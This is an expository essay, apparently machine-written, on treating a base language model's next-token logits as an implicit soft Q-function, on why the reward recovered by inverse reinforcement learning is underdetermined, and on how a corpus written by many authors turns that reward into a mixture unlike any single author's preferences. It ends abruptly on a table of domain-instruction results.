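# Whose values a pretrained language model's implicit Q-function describes

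## How next-token probabilities can be read as a reward

The scores that a language model gives to possible next words can be read as the scores of an agent that chooses words to collect a reward. Read this way, they are called the model's implicit Q-function, and a short calculation turns them into the reward. The method comes from inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers a goal that would explain observed behaviour. The behaviour is usually that of a particular person, such as a skilled driver. But a language model learns from text by very many people, and from some text that no person wrote, so it is unclear whose reward the calculation returns.

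The question arises most clearly for base models, which are language models that have finished pretraining and had no training since. Pretraining uses a very large body of text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model takes in the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Engineers often design a reward for post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. They don't design one for pretraining, so any reward that a base model's scores contain came from the text.

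### Text as a series of choices

Reinforcement learning describes behaviour as a Markov decision process, in which an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, fit text generation into this frame. The state s is the prefix, which is the prompt and everything written after it so far. The action a is the next token. Choosing a in state s always leads to the state s′, which is s with a added at the end. The process stops after H tokens, or earlier if the agent chooses a special token that ends the text. The model's next-token probabilities, written π(a|s), are the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. The states form a tree, because every token makes the prefix longer and the text never returns to an earlier one.

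An agent that cared only about reward would fit a language model badly. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out, such an agent typically uses a single action in each state, whereas a language model spreads its probability over many tokens. An observer could also learn very little from an agent of that kind: a reward that is the same for every action makes all behaviour optimal, and so explains anything. The usual remedy is to suppose that the agent also values variety. It maximises the expected sum of its rewards plus α times the entropy of its choices, where entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are and α, the temperature, is a positive number that sets how much the spread counts. Three equations describe the best behaviour for this "soft" agent:

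Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′)

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α), with the sum running over all tokens a

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α)

Q is the soft Q-function, the value of taking an action now and acting well afterwards. V is the soft value of a state, a smoothed maximum that is close to the Q of the best available token when α is small. No reward follows the end of a text, so V is zero there. The third equation is a softmax, so a token whose Q is higher by α is about 2.7 times as likely.

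A language model picks tokens by a softmax over its logits, just as a maximum-entropy reinforcement learning policy picks actions by a softmax over Q-values. Reading next-token probabilities as a reward depends on this similarity. We treat the logits as Q-values and ask what reward would have produced them.

### From scores to a reward

The first equation gives the answer once r stands alone on one side:

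r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s′)

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, a method for imitating an expert from recorded behaviour, named this step the inverse soft Bellman operator. The ordinary soft Bellman operator builds Q up from rewards, and the inverse takes Q apart again. For a fixed policy, they proved, the correspondence is one-to-one: each Q goes with exactly one reward. The third equation also gives Q(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s), and substituting this produces a more revealing form of the recovered reward:

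r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

So the reward for a token is its log-probability, scaled by α, plus the drop in value from the old prefix to the new one. Over a whole text the value terms cancel in pairs, because the V(s′) subtracted at one token is the V(s) added at the next. Only the first survives. Writing s₁ for the prompt, the return, which is the sum of rewards over the text, comes to

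α log π(text|s₁) + V(s₁)

or the log-probability of the text plus a constant that depends on the prompt alone.

Suppose that α is 1 and the prompt is "The sky is". A model gives "blue" a probability of 0.8 and "falling" 0.2. It ends the text after "blue" with probability 0.9 and after "falling" with probability 0.5. The text "blue" then has probability 0.72 and a return of −0.33 plus the constant, and the text "falling" has probability 0.1 and a return of −2.30 plus the same constant. The returns differ by 1.97, which is the logarithm of 7.2, because the first text is 7.2 times as probable as the second. Li and colleagues conclude that a response that occurs often in the training data gets a high likelihood from the model, and therefore a high reward.

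### Next-token training as inverse reinforcement learning

One could object that anybody can rename logits "Q", and that the name proves nothing. Li and colleagues' Proposition 1 is their reply. They start from an objective for offline inverse reinforcement learning, "offline" meaning that the learner has a fixed set of demonstrations and cannot try things out. The task is to find the function Q that makes the following quantity as large as possible, summed over every token in the data:

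Q(s,a) − α log Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/α)

The second term is V(s), so the expression is Q(s,a) − V(s), which equals α log π(a|s) for Q's softmax policy π. Maximising the sum therefore means finding the Q whose softmax makes the data most probable. Next-token training does the same with logits, so the logits of a model trained this way are a solution of the inverse reinforcement learning problem, as the proposition states.

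The proof rewrites one formula, and how much it shows depends on how much inverse reinforcement learning the objective still contains. Garg and colleagues' original objective includes a term that penalises some rewards relative to others. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) derive the likelihood from that objective by dropping the penalty and the discounting of future rewards. This leaves the total recovered reward of the demonstrations minus the value of their starting points, which the same cancellation as before turns into a sum of log-probabilities.

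*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) keeps the penalty. Its loss is the ordinary next-token loss plus λ times the square of the recovered reward, which in suitable units is log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′), where γ is the discount rate. When λ is above zero, training has to keep the values of neighbouring prefixes in line with each other, or the squared rewards grow. Setting λ to zero leaves plain next-token prediction, so pretraining is the special case of inverse reinforcement learning that lacks the only term tying the value of one prefix to the value of the next. Proposition 1 is correct, but the solution it describes is one of a great many.

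### What the probabilities leave open

Adding the same number to every logit at a given prefix changes neither the probabilities nor the next-token loss, since the softmax depends only on differences between logits. Wulfmeier and colleagues encountered this problem when they used a trained model's logits as starting values for Q. They note that the differences Q − V were sound, but V could be "arbitrarily inaccurate". A trained network does have a particular offset at each prefix, and one can compute rewards with it, but the training data did not determine that offset.

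In the toy case, adding 5 to every logit at the prefix "The sky is blue" doesn't change what the model writes, but it raises V at that prefix by 5. The reward for choosing "blue" therefore falls from −0.22 to −5.22, and the reward for ending the text there rises from −0.11 to 4.89. The reward for "falling" stays at −1.61, so the rewards for individual tokens now make the agent seem to prefer "falling" to "blue", although it writes "blue" four times as often. The return of the finished text "blue" is still −0.33.

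This is generally called shaping freedom. For any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward lowers both Q(s,a) and V(s) by Φ(s), so their difference and the policy stay the same. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that such changes do not affect optimal behaviour in ordinary reinforcement learning. In *From r to Q* (2024), Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues extended this result to language models and identified the potential with the free offset in the logits.

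Cao and colleagues showed how much freedom a soft agent's policy leaves in its reward. For any policy that gives every action some probability, and any value function, exactly one reward fits both. They also give a counting argument. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k−1) because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves n numbers free, which for text means one for every unfinished prefix. More data do not help, since this freedom remains even when the policy is known perfectly. Econometricians met the same obstacle when inferring people's preferences from sequences of choices, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving it there in 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general state and action spaces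 and finds only one further ambiguity, that rewards can take any value on events that never happen.

The known ways to identify a reward from behavior don't work for text. Cao and colleagues show that observing two agents with the same reward but different known discount rates, or sufficiently different environments, reveals that reward up to a constant. But writers' discount rates are unknown, and their environments don't differ, since adding a token to a prefix works the same way for every writer. A second method applies when the reward does not change over time and the process has a fixed length, but it requires that the agent can reach every state in some common number of steps. Text doesn't meet this requirement, because a five-token prefix can be reached only at step five.

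Whole-text returns are much better determined than per-token rewards. Shaping terms cancel along a text, as the value terms do, so fixing α also fixes the differences in return between finished texts that share a prompt. Differences between texts with different prompts remain undetermined, because each prompt has its own arbitrary V(s₁). (If every document starts from the empty prefix, there is only one such constant, and the return ranks all documents by probability.) These arbitrary constants may partly explain a result of Wulfmeier and colleagues, who had models write summaries, translations and solutions to mathematics problems, then measured the rank correlation between each text's total recovered reward and a standard quality score. For models trained by plain likelihood, the correlations lay between −0.05 and 0.04. For models trained with their penalty and some of the model's own output,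 they ranged from 0.17 for mathematics to 0.65 for summaries. Each correlation was computed over a whole validation set, so texts with different prompts, and hence different constants, were ranked together. However, these were fine-tuned models, and the two groups differed in both the penalty and the training data, so the results do not isolate the effect of the constants.

The analyst also makes two choices that cannot be checked against any amount of text. The first is the temperature, α. Probabilities fix only the ratio of reward to temperature, so doubling both leaves the behaviour unchanged. The second is the agent's default, meaning how it picks tokens when it has no reason to prefer one over another. An entropy bonus assumes that the agent picks uniformly at random from the vocabulary. Rafailov and colleagues, who study a post-training method, assume instead that the default is a reference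 model, usually the model as it was before that stage of training. The log-probability in the recovered reward then becomes the logarithm of the ratio of π(a|s) to the reference model's probability. This is a bigger change than shaping because it can reverse the order of two finished texts, since a common sentence earns little if the reference model also gives it a high probability. A base model has no obvious reference model, as there is in post-training, so the uniform default is a convention.

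### Some reward always fits

Cao and colleagues' theorem requires only that the policy give every action some probability, which a softmax over finite scores guarantees. Rafailov and colleagues state the consequence for language models: a model "is always the optimal soft Q-functions for some reward function", though that reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved". The simplest such reward is log π(a|s). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses this reward and sets the value of every state to zero, which satisfies the equations when α is 1. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses the same reward to represent all the rewards that explain the behaviour equally well.

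The guarantee holds even for systems that nobody would say have goals. A network with random weights that has never seen any text is soft-optimal for some reward. So is a program that prints letters at the rates at which they occur in English, and its reward is highest for the letter e. We therefore learn nothing about a base model, or about the people whose writing it learned from, by finding that it has such a reward. The recovered reward is more than log-probability under another name only if an agent's choices produced the text and the calculation approximates that agent's reward.

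### The single expert

Li and colleagues assume such an agent. In their error analysis, the demonstrations come from an "expert" whose policy is soft-optimal for an unknown true reward. They accept that, because of shaping freedom, even complete knowledge of the expert's policy would not identify the true reward, so they claim only that the recovered reward compares responses well. For two responses to the same prompt, they convert the difference in return into a probability of preferring one to the other, using first the true reward and then the recovered one. The two probabilities differ by at most αHε/2, where H is the length of the responses and ε is the largest gap, at any token after any prefix, between the model's log-probability and the expert's. The bound is loose for long texts. With α at 1, responses of 500 tokens and a gap of only 0.01, it comes to 2.5, although two probabilities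 can never differ by more than 1. The reasoning is still sound, and it shows that if the model matches the expert closely enough, the recovered reward gives nearly the same preferences as the true one.

The assumption is strong even for a single writer. The writer must produce each token with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), with the same α throughout, so that a continuation worth α log 2 more than another appears exactly twice as often. Accidental errors, habits and ignorance all count as preferences. This may be a tolerable idealisation for a small set of demonstrations that a company commissioned to one standard, and Wulfmeier and colleagues and *Beyond Imitation* deal mainly with fine-tuning on such sets. Wulfmeier and colleagues hope to extend their methods to pretraining data, but concede that such data are "less optimal and representative of preferred model behavior". Li and colleagues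 also apply their result to pretraining, where the text comes from very many authors. Their guarantee carries over only if all of that text can be treated as the work of one expert who is soft-optimal for one true reward.

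## What the reward becomes when the text has many authors

Suppose that every author satisfies the assumption Li and colleagues make about their single expert, but that the authors want different things. Author i is soft-optimal, at temperature 1, for a return R_i. The value terms cancel along a text as before, so author i writes text x with probability

p_i(x) = exp(R_i(x) − V_i(start))

V_i(start) is the soft value of the blank page for author i. It equals the logarithm of Σ exp(R_i(x)) over all texts, so subtracting it from each R_i(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The difference R_i(x) − V_i(start) is the author's normalised return for text x.

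If a share w_i of the documents comes from author i, then a document picked at random is x with probability Σ w_i p_i(x). A model that has learned the corpus perfectly gives x the same probability, and the logarithm of that probability is the recovered return, up to the usual constant:

R(x) = log Σ w_i exp(R_i(x) − V_i(start))

This is a soft maximum, the same function that produces V from the Q-values of individual tokens. With n authors, it is never below the largest of the terms log w_i + R_i(x) − V_i(start), and never more than log n above it. A text therefore gets a high reward if one sizeable group of authors often writes it. Authors who would never write it lower its reward very little. If they supply half of the corpus, they halve the text's probability, which lowers the reward by log 2, or 0.69, however much they dislike it. In an average of the normalised returns, their dislike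 would count in full and could outweigh any amount of enthusiasm from other authors.

### A compromise in last place

For example, a corpus might consist of letters about a planned road, half by one author and half by another. Letter A is in favor of the road, letter B is against it, and letter C is a request for a smaller one.

| Letter | Author 1 | Author 2 | Mixture | Recovered return (log of the mixture) | Average of the authors' log-probabilities |
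|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.45 | −0.80 | −2.36 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.45 | −0.80 | −2.36 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −2.30 | −2.30 |

The recovered return ranks the compromise last, although each author writes it ten times as often as the other's favourite. Averaging the two authors' log-probabilities ranks it first, by only 0.06. That margin is specific to these numbers, but the conflict is general. When both authors write a compromise equally often, averaging ranks it first if its probability exceeds 0.094, the geometric mean of 0.89 and 0.01, while the mixture ranks it first only if its probability exceeds 0.45, their arithmetic mean. As the authors become more opposed, the geometric mean falls towards zero and the arithmetic mean stays near a half.

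### Harsanyi's average

Welfare economics suggests that the reward would be an average of the individual writers' rewards. Its best-known argument for averaging is the Aggregation Theorem, which goes back to Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) sets out the theorem's conditions. The individuals and a social observer must all rank gambles by expected utility, as defined by von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the observer must respect the Pareto principle, which says that an option everyone prefers is better. Under these conditions, the observer's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

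The recovered return is not a weighted sum, so it must violate one of these conditions. It satisfies the Pareto principle for single texts but not for gambles. If every author writes one text more often than another, the mixture also gives that text a higher probability. But suppose the two letter-writers must choose between C for certain and a coin toss between A and B, and they judge by expected normalised return. Each expects −2.36 from the toss and −2.30 from C, so both choose C. An agent with the recovered return as its utility expects −0.80 from the toss and −2.30 from C, so it chooses the toss even though both writers prefer C.

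That doesn't make the average a measure of what the authors jointly want. The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such", because utilities that represent choices among gambles need not measure how well off anyone is. Fleurbaey and Mongin partly answer him. They start from an observer who already ranks outcomes that involve no risk by the sum of people's welfare, and assume that this ranking extends to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. Anyone else who meets the conditions must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the same welfare functions. Sen's objection is harder to answer for text, because a normalised return comes from how often a person writes something. The data don't include writers' choices among gambles over finished texts, so the coin toss example relied on an assumption about how the authors would judge the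 toss.

### Two ways to pool probabilities

Statisticians and philosophers study the same contrast as a problem of opinion pooling, or combining several people's probabilities into one set. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, define the two main rules. A linear pool is a weighted arithmetic average of the probabilities. A logarithmic pool, also called geometric, raises each person's probability to the power of that person's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products to sum to one. The mixture of authors is a linear pool. The logarithmic pool corresponds to Harsanyi's sum, since it averages log-probabilities, and it gives the three letters probabilities of 0.327, 0.327 and 0.346.

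Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat each author as an agent whose utility for an outcome is its log-probability. They take a weighted sum of these utilities, citing Harsanyi, and apply a softmax to it, which gives the logarithmic pool. They describe the linear pool as a random dictatorship, in which a lottery picks one member to decide alone. A corpus comes about in much the same way, because each document's author can usually choose its wording without the other authors' agreement.

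Lee and colleagues also score each pool for each member by the expected value of that member's own log-probability. Under a linear pool, no member can score higher than it would alone unless another scores lower. Under a logarithmic pool with at least three possible outcomes, all members can gain, though they don't always. Each letter-writer scores −0.38 alone, −2.36 in the linear pool and −2.34 in the logarithmic pool, so for authors this opposed, the choice of rule changes which letter comes first but has almost no effect on either author's score.

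If a language model has learned the corpus, its probabilities match the linear pool of the authors, however it computes them. The last layer of the network does add contributions to the logits, which amounts to logarithmic pooling, and Lee and colleagues count this match as a further benefit of the logarithmic pool. They chose it because it follows from adding up log-probabilities, which training maximises, and because it can make every member better off. But their analysis concerns parts into which one might divide a trained model, and these parts need not be authors. They prove that any distribution with no zero probabilities can be split into any number of distinct components that pool logarithmically to give it back. The mixture 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 has many such splits, most of them into components that resemble neither letter-writer.

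### How the author weights change within a text

A mixture over whole texts is also a mixture over next tokens, but with weights that depend on the prefix s:

w_i(s) = w_i p_i(s) / Σ w_j p_j(s)

Here p_i(s) is the probability that a text by author i begins with s. The formula is Bayes' rule, with the author's share of the corpus as the prior. When another token a arrives, author i's weight changes by the factor π_i(a|s)/π(a|s), where π_i is the author's policy and π is the mixture's. Authors who would have been more likely than the mixture to choose that token gain weight, and the rest lose it. The recovered reward for the token is

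r(s,a) = log Σ w_i(s) π_i(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

The shaping freedom is in the value terms. The first term depends on the prefix through both the weights and what each author would write next, so it can change even when no author's attitude to the token has changed.

Suppose some letters open with "Dear neighbours", which author 1 uses in 9% of letters and author 2 in 1%, regardless of the position the letter takes. After this greeting, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the mixture gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. The difference in recovered return between A and B rises from 0 to 2.10, although author 1 still prefers A to B by 4.49 and author 2 still prefers B to A by the same amount. Someone who read the recovered reward as one agent's preferences would conclude that the greeting had changed that agent's preferences about the road.

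The letters are also evidence of who wrote them. If the two authors start with equal weights, an A raises author 1's weight to 0.99, while a C leaves the weights equal because both authors write it equally often. When a model generates text, its early tokens shift the weights in the same way, and its later tokens follow the shifted weights. The texts it produces have the same distribution as texts made by picking one author at random, according to the starting weights, and having that author write the whole text.

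Work on opinion pooling contains the same updating rule. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) report Raiffa's 1968 theorem that if a group's opinion is a linear pool both before and after it learns something, each member's weight must change in proportion to the probability that the member gave to the evidence. If the weights stayed fixed, the result would depend on whether the members updated before or after pooling. Madansky showed in 1964 that, with fixed weights, the order makes no difference only if one member has all the weight or the members agree on certain probabilities. The order never matters for a logarithmic pool with fixed weights, and Dietrich and List count this in its favour when everyone has the same information. Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that fixed weights are desirable. They imagine two equally expert racegoers who disagree about whether a horse won yesterday,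 one thinking it likely and the other unlikely. When the newspaper reports that the horse won, the first has earned more weight for predictions about today's race. The case for changing the weights is stronger for a document, because there is a fact about who wrote it and each word is evidence about that fact.

Utilities can be averaged with weights that change over time. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) considers a machine that acts for two people with different goals and different beliefs. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one of them without being worse for the other. Such a policy maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities, and the weights shift over time towards the person whose beliefs better predicted the machine's observations. If both have the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's formula. *Servant of Many Masters*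 (2017) derives the same result by treating the two people's models of the world as two hypotheses and updating on the evidence. The evidence in both papers is what the machine observes, and the equivalent in a text is the words the author chose. An author therefore gains weight in the mixture when the text so far reads as that author would have written it. If the early words conflict with an author's preferences, that author has less influence over the rest of the text.

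### What sets the starting weights

The starting weights are shares of the training data, so nobody has to choose them. Next-token training counts each occurrence of a prefix once, so an author's weight after a given prefix is the fraction of its occurrences that the author wrote. Someone who has posted a thousand reviews counts a thousand times as much as someone who has posted one, and a program that fills in weather reports from a template counts for every report. These weights needn't match the equal weights of classical utilitarianism or the competence-based weights that Dietrich and List mention.

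Copying and filtering change the mixture further. If the corpus contains nine copies of each of author 1's letters and one of each of author 2's, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the mixture moves to 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, as it did after the greeting. But people usually repost particular texts, and filters usually remove particular texts, rather than everything by one author. Let c(x) be the average number of copies of x in the training data for each time an author wrote it. The probability of x is then proportional to c(x) Σ w_i p_i(x), so its recovered return changes by log c(x), up to a constant. A text with 100 copies for each original gains 4.61, slightly more than the difference between author 1's favourite and least favourite letters.

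A filter has the opposite effect. If it deletes half of all B letters, the mixture becomes 0.58 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.13 for C, and B's return falls by 0.69 relative to A and C. An analyst who knew the author of each surviving letter would still misjudge author 2, who now seems to supply 36% of the letters and to write B 80% of the time. The recovered reward therefore depends partly on readers who reposted the text, engineers who removed duplicates, and whoever chose the filter, none of whom wrote any of it.

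### Consistency looks like strength of preference

So far we have set every author's temperature to 1 by convention. Author 1 writes A 89 times as often as B, which implies a preference for A of 4.49 at temperature 1. The same behaviour would imply a preference of 44.9 at temperature 10, for someone who cares a great deal but writes erratically, and 0.449 at temperature 0.1, for someone who cares little but writes very consistently. Behaviour fixes only the ratio of reward to temperature, so we can't distinguish consistency from strength of preference, however much of an author's text we have.

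The temperature only sets the units when there is a single author, but with several it affects which text comes first. If author 1's temperature rises to 2 and both letter-writers' returns stay the same, author 1 writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.69, 0.07 and 0.23, and the mixture gives them 0.35, 0.48 and 0.17. Letter B now comes first, although neither author's preferences have changed, because author 2 acts on their own preferences more reliably than author 1 does. Formulaic text also benefits, because a template that always produces one sentence puts all its weight in the mixture on that sentence, while a thoughtful writer with the same weight spreads it over many ways of making a point.

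Averaging the authors' returns doesn't avoid the problem, because it requires a common scale. As Fleurbaey and Mongin note, a classical utilitarian must assume that different people's utilities are comparable. Setting every temperature to 1 supplies a scale, but it treats the more consistent writer as the one who cares more.

### Learning from several demonstrators

Most early methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume that a single reward explains all the demonstrations. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, note that this assumption is hard to meet in practice. Several groups have tried to drop it. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) covers both different experts doing one task and experts doing different tasks, using prior assumptions about how similar the tasks or experts are.

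*Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) sorts demonstrations into clusters by intention. Its example is a driver who goes to the shops carefully one day and rushes to a meeting the next, without telling the observer which trip is which. The method starts with random guesses at the reward for each of K intentions. It then alternates between calculating the probability that each trip served each intention and re-estimating the rewards with those probabilities as weights. Each intention ends up with its own reward and a weight equal to its share of the trips. The method models behaviour with a softmax over Q-values, as we do when we read a language model as an implicit Q-function. The paper tests it on grids with puddles to avoid and in a simulated car on a highway.

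When the learner later has to act, it first sees part of a new demonstration and uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability of each intention behind it. The mixture of authors treats evidence the same way. But the learner then averages the rewards, weighted by these probabilities, and maximises the average. Given the two letter-writers and no clue as to which of them it was serving, it would write C. A language model that assigned the same probabilities to the authors would write A or B nine times in ten. The outputs differ because the learner acts on behalf of someone whose identity it does not know, whereas next-token training rewards only a correct prediction of what that person would write.

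Clustering also has practical limits. It normally requires knowing the number of intentions in advance, a problem that *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) addresses by inferring the number from unlabelled demonstrations, using a prior that allows new clusters as the data require them. Choi and Kim's method can also do this. According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), most methods for several intentions still handle only discrete states and don't generalise to large continuous state spaces. One method it discusses sorted students into types using 17 discrete features. The states in a text are also discrete, but there are so many possible prefixes that almost every long one in a corpus is unique, and the number of authors is unknown.

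Other researchers have studied whether adding experts can narrow down a reward that they share. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn Cao and colleagues' result about experts with different discount rates or environments into a test of whether the experts' behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. The test uses the rank of a matrix that represents the experts' environments. No number of experts will identify the reward if part of the situation evolves independently of what they do. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, do not assume that the discount rates are known, which leaves more rewards compatible with the behaviour. If the analyst assumes the wrong rates, a reward may fit every expert and still be false. In the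 paper's experiments with more than two experts, however, only a small set of rates allowed any reward to fit.

Suboptimal experts can help as well. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) suppose we observe one optimal expert and several weaker ones, and know a limit on how far each falls short. If a weaker expert takes an action that the best one avoids and still does almost as well, the action cannot be very bad. In the paper's simplest example, with two actions, the difference between their rewards can be no larger than the known shortfall. A weaker expert is informative only if it behaves differently from the best one and performs nearly as well.

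Little of this carries over to a corpus. Two soft-optimal authors with the same return and the same temperature write identically, so the second supplies more data but no new constraint. Poiani and colleagues' constraints concern actions that the best expert never takes, so they don't apply to a soft-optimal author, who gives every token some probability. The constraints also require knowing which expert is best and how far each of the others falls short, and nobody knows this for writers on the internet. Most importantly, these results assume that the experts share a reward, but authors in a corpus often want opposite things.

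Rewards are harder to infer when the authors differ in their rewards and are unlabelled. The mixture 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 could equally come from one author who likes A and B the same. Documents containing two letters by the same author can distinguish these cases only if the reward for a letter cannot depend on the letter before it. Under that assumption, a single author would choose each letter independently and produce A followed by A in 20% of documents and A followed by B in another 20%. The two-author corpus has A followed by A in 40% of documents and A followed by B in fewer than 1%. Without the assumption, a single author who likes A and B equally but strongly prefers not to switch between them could produce exactly the same documents as the two authors.

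Babeş-Vroman and colleagues rule out such explanations by requiring each reward to be a weighted sum of known features of the current state and action. In their grids, the state is the traveller's position and does not include how the traveller got there. In text, the state is everything written so far, and the inverse soft Bellman calculation allows the reward to depend on any of it in any way. The calculation will therefore return one reward that accounts for the whole corpus, however many people wrote it, and disagreements between authors will appear as one agent's sensitivity to context.

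## The view that it is the reward of one composite author

One view is that the reward belongs to the single agent that the calculation describes. This agent is a composite author, an imagined writer whose reward would explain the whole corpus, and a base model's implicit Q-function belongs to that writer. Li and colleagues need such an author because their analysis attributes the training text to one expert with one true reward.

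This view is harder to refute than it looks, because some reward fits the mixture of a corpus's many authors, and the mathematics requires nothing more of a composite author. We also don't need to know who wrote what. A crowd can have a purpose that its members pursue imperfectly, as when thousands of people give directions to the same station. We learn little about that purpose from their individual mistakes, so a reward fitted to the whole crowd might describe it better than a reward fitted to any one member.

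### What the error bound guarantees

Li and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that the probability of preferring one response to another under the recovered reward differs from the expert's by at most αHε/2. Each return depends on a sum of H log-probabilities, each off by at most ε and multiplied by α, so each return is off by at most αHε and the difference between two returns by at most 2αHε. The logistic function turns that difference into a probability, and its slope is at most 1/4, so the probability is off by at most αHε/2.

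None of these steps requires the expert to be a person. If the expert is the mixture, a model that has learned the corpus perfectly has an ε of zero, and its recovered reward reproduces the mixture's preferences exactly. In the example of two letter-writers who disagree about a road, the mixture prefers the letter in favour to the letter against with probability 0.5, while author 1 would prefer it with probability 0.99 and author 2 with probability 0.01. The guarantee therefore holds for the composite author, but the recovered preference probability is off by 0.49 for each letter-writer.

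If we instead name author 1 as the expert and treat each letter as a single token, ε is 3.81, the gap for letter B. The bound is then 1.9, which is too large to rule anything out. The theorem gives a useful guarantee about an actual writer only if that writer's probabilities are close to the mixture's at every token. If everyone who contributed to a corpus wrote very much alike, the guarantee would cover all of them.

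### Whether the composite author's reward is unique

*LC-ERD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to reason better using rewards computed from its own logits, and an appendix makes the stronger claim that pretraining singles out one such reward. The paper accepts that two rewards explain the same policy if they differ by a shaping term. But it argues that a language model has to normalise its probabilities over the vocabulary at every step, and that this anchors the potential in the shaping term and "effectively eliminates the reward ambiguity". It concludes that this leaves a "unique minimal-norm reward", the smallest one that fits the data, which converges during training to the "ground-truth energy field" behind the corpus. If this were right, the composite author would have definite preferences about every token as well as about whole texts.

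Normalisation has the opposite effect, because it cancels any number added to every logit at a prefix and so leaves the offset free. In Chen and colleagues' gradient formula, the derivative of the loss with respect to a token's logit is the model's probability for that token minus the data's, divided by α. Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so the derivatives add up to zero across the vocabulary. The loss therefore doesn't favour any offset, however long training continues.

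Two trained networks with the same probabilities can therefore have different offsets, and so give different rewards. Once we choose how to measure size, there is a smallest reward among those that fit, but next-token training does not select for it. Wulfmeier and colleagues' penalty favours small rewards, but pretraining does not include it. Chen and colleagues add their own shaping term to the recovered reward and note that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so at least two rewards explain that policy.

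Elsewhere in the literature, the analyst has to make a choice to get a unique reward. Like Cao and colleagues' theorem, a lemma in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a single reward only once someone has chosen a value function. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* makes the choice through a normalisation, such as fixing the reward of one reference action in every state, and suggests basing it on knowledge of the subject. For instance, if people can always decline to act, declining might reasonably have a reward of zero. The obvious equivalent for text is to give ending a document a reward of zero. Breaking off mid-sentence would then earn the same as stopping after a finished sentence, and it is hard to think of a writer who values the two equally.

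The convergence claim also assumes that a single reward generated the corpus. If there were several authors, perfect training leads to the logarithm of the mixture of their distributions, which none of them was following when they wrote.

The composite view can still hold, however, even if the reward is not unique. Shaping does not affect differences in return between finished texts that share a prompt. Similarly, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* proves that log-probability can replace the unknown reward when calculating the difference in expected return between two policies. So once we choose a temperature and a default, the composite author has a definite ranking of texts, though no definite reward for each token.

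### Preference tests

Li and colleagues tested that ranking on RM-Bench, a benchmark where a reward model must pick the better of two responses to a prompt. They added up the recovered reward over each response's tokens and chose the response with the higher total. Because the value terms cancel, this amounts to choosing the more probable response under the model.

The recovered reward was right in 70.2% of cases on average, compared with 70.1% for the best of four reward models trained on preference data and 64.6% for the best of three other methods that need no training. It did well on safety (91.2%) and chat (84.7%), but only a little better than chance on mathematics (56.7%) and code (53.2%). It scored 49.4% on the pairs the benchmark classes as hard.

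These are good results for a method that needs no preference data, but they provide little evidence about the people who wrote a pretraining corpus. The test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already gone through post-training. Li and colleagues call it their base model only because they started from it. Post-training usually teaches a model to give helpful and safe answers, so the high scores on chat and safety may well come from that stage rather than from the pretraining text.

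Li and colleagues ran a second test on preference data from four domains. They made four versions of the reward, each by putting an instruction that matched one domain in front of the text, and tried every version on every domain's data. The table shows how often each version picked the preferred response.

| Instruction | Academic data | Business data | Literature and art data | Entertainment data |
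|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 76.89% | 67.17% | 57.45% | 52.57% |
| Business | 65.09% | 69.21% | 51.44% | 51.17% |
| Literature and art | 32.00% | 32.94% | 62.97% | 36.12% |
| Entertainment | 30.41% | 38.65% | 38.69% | 72.09% |

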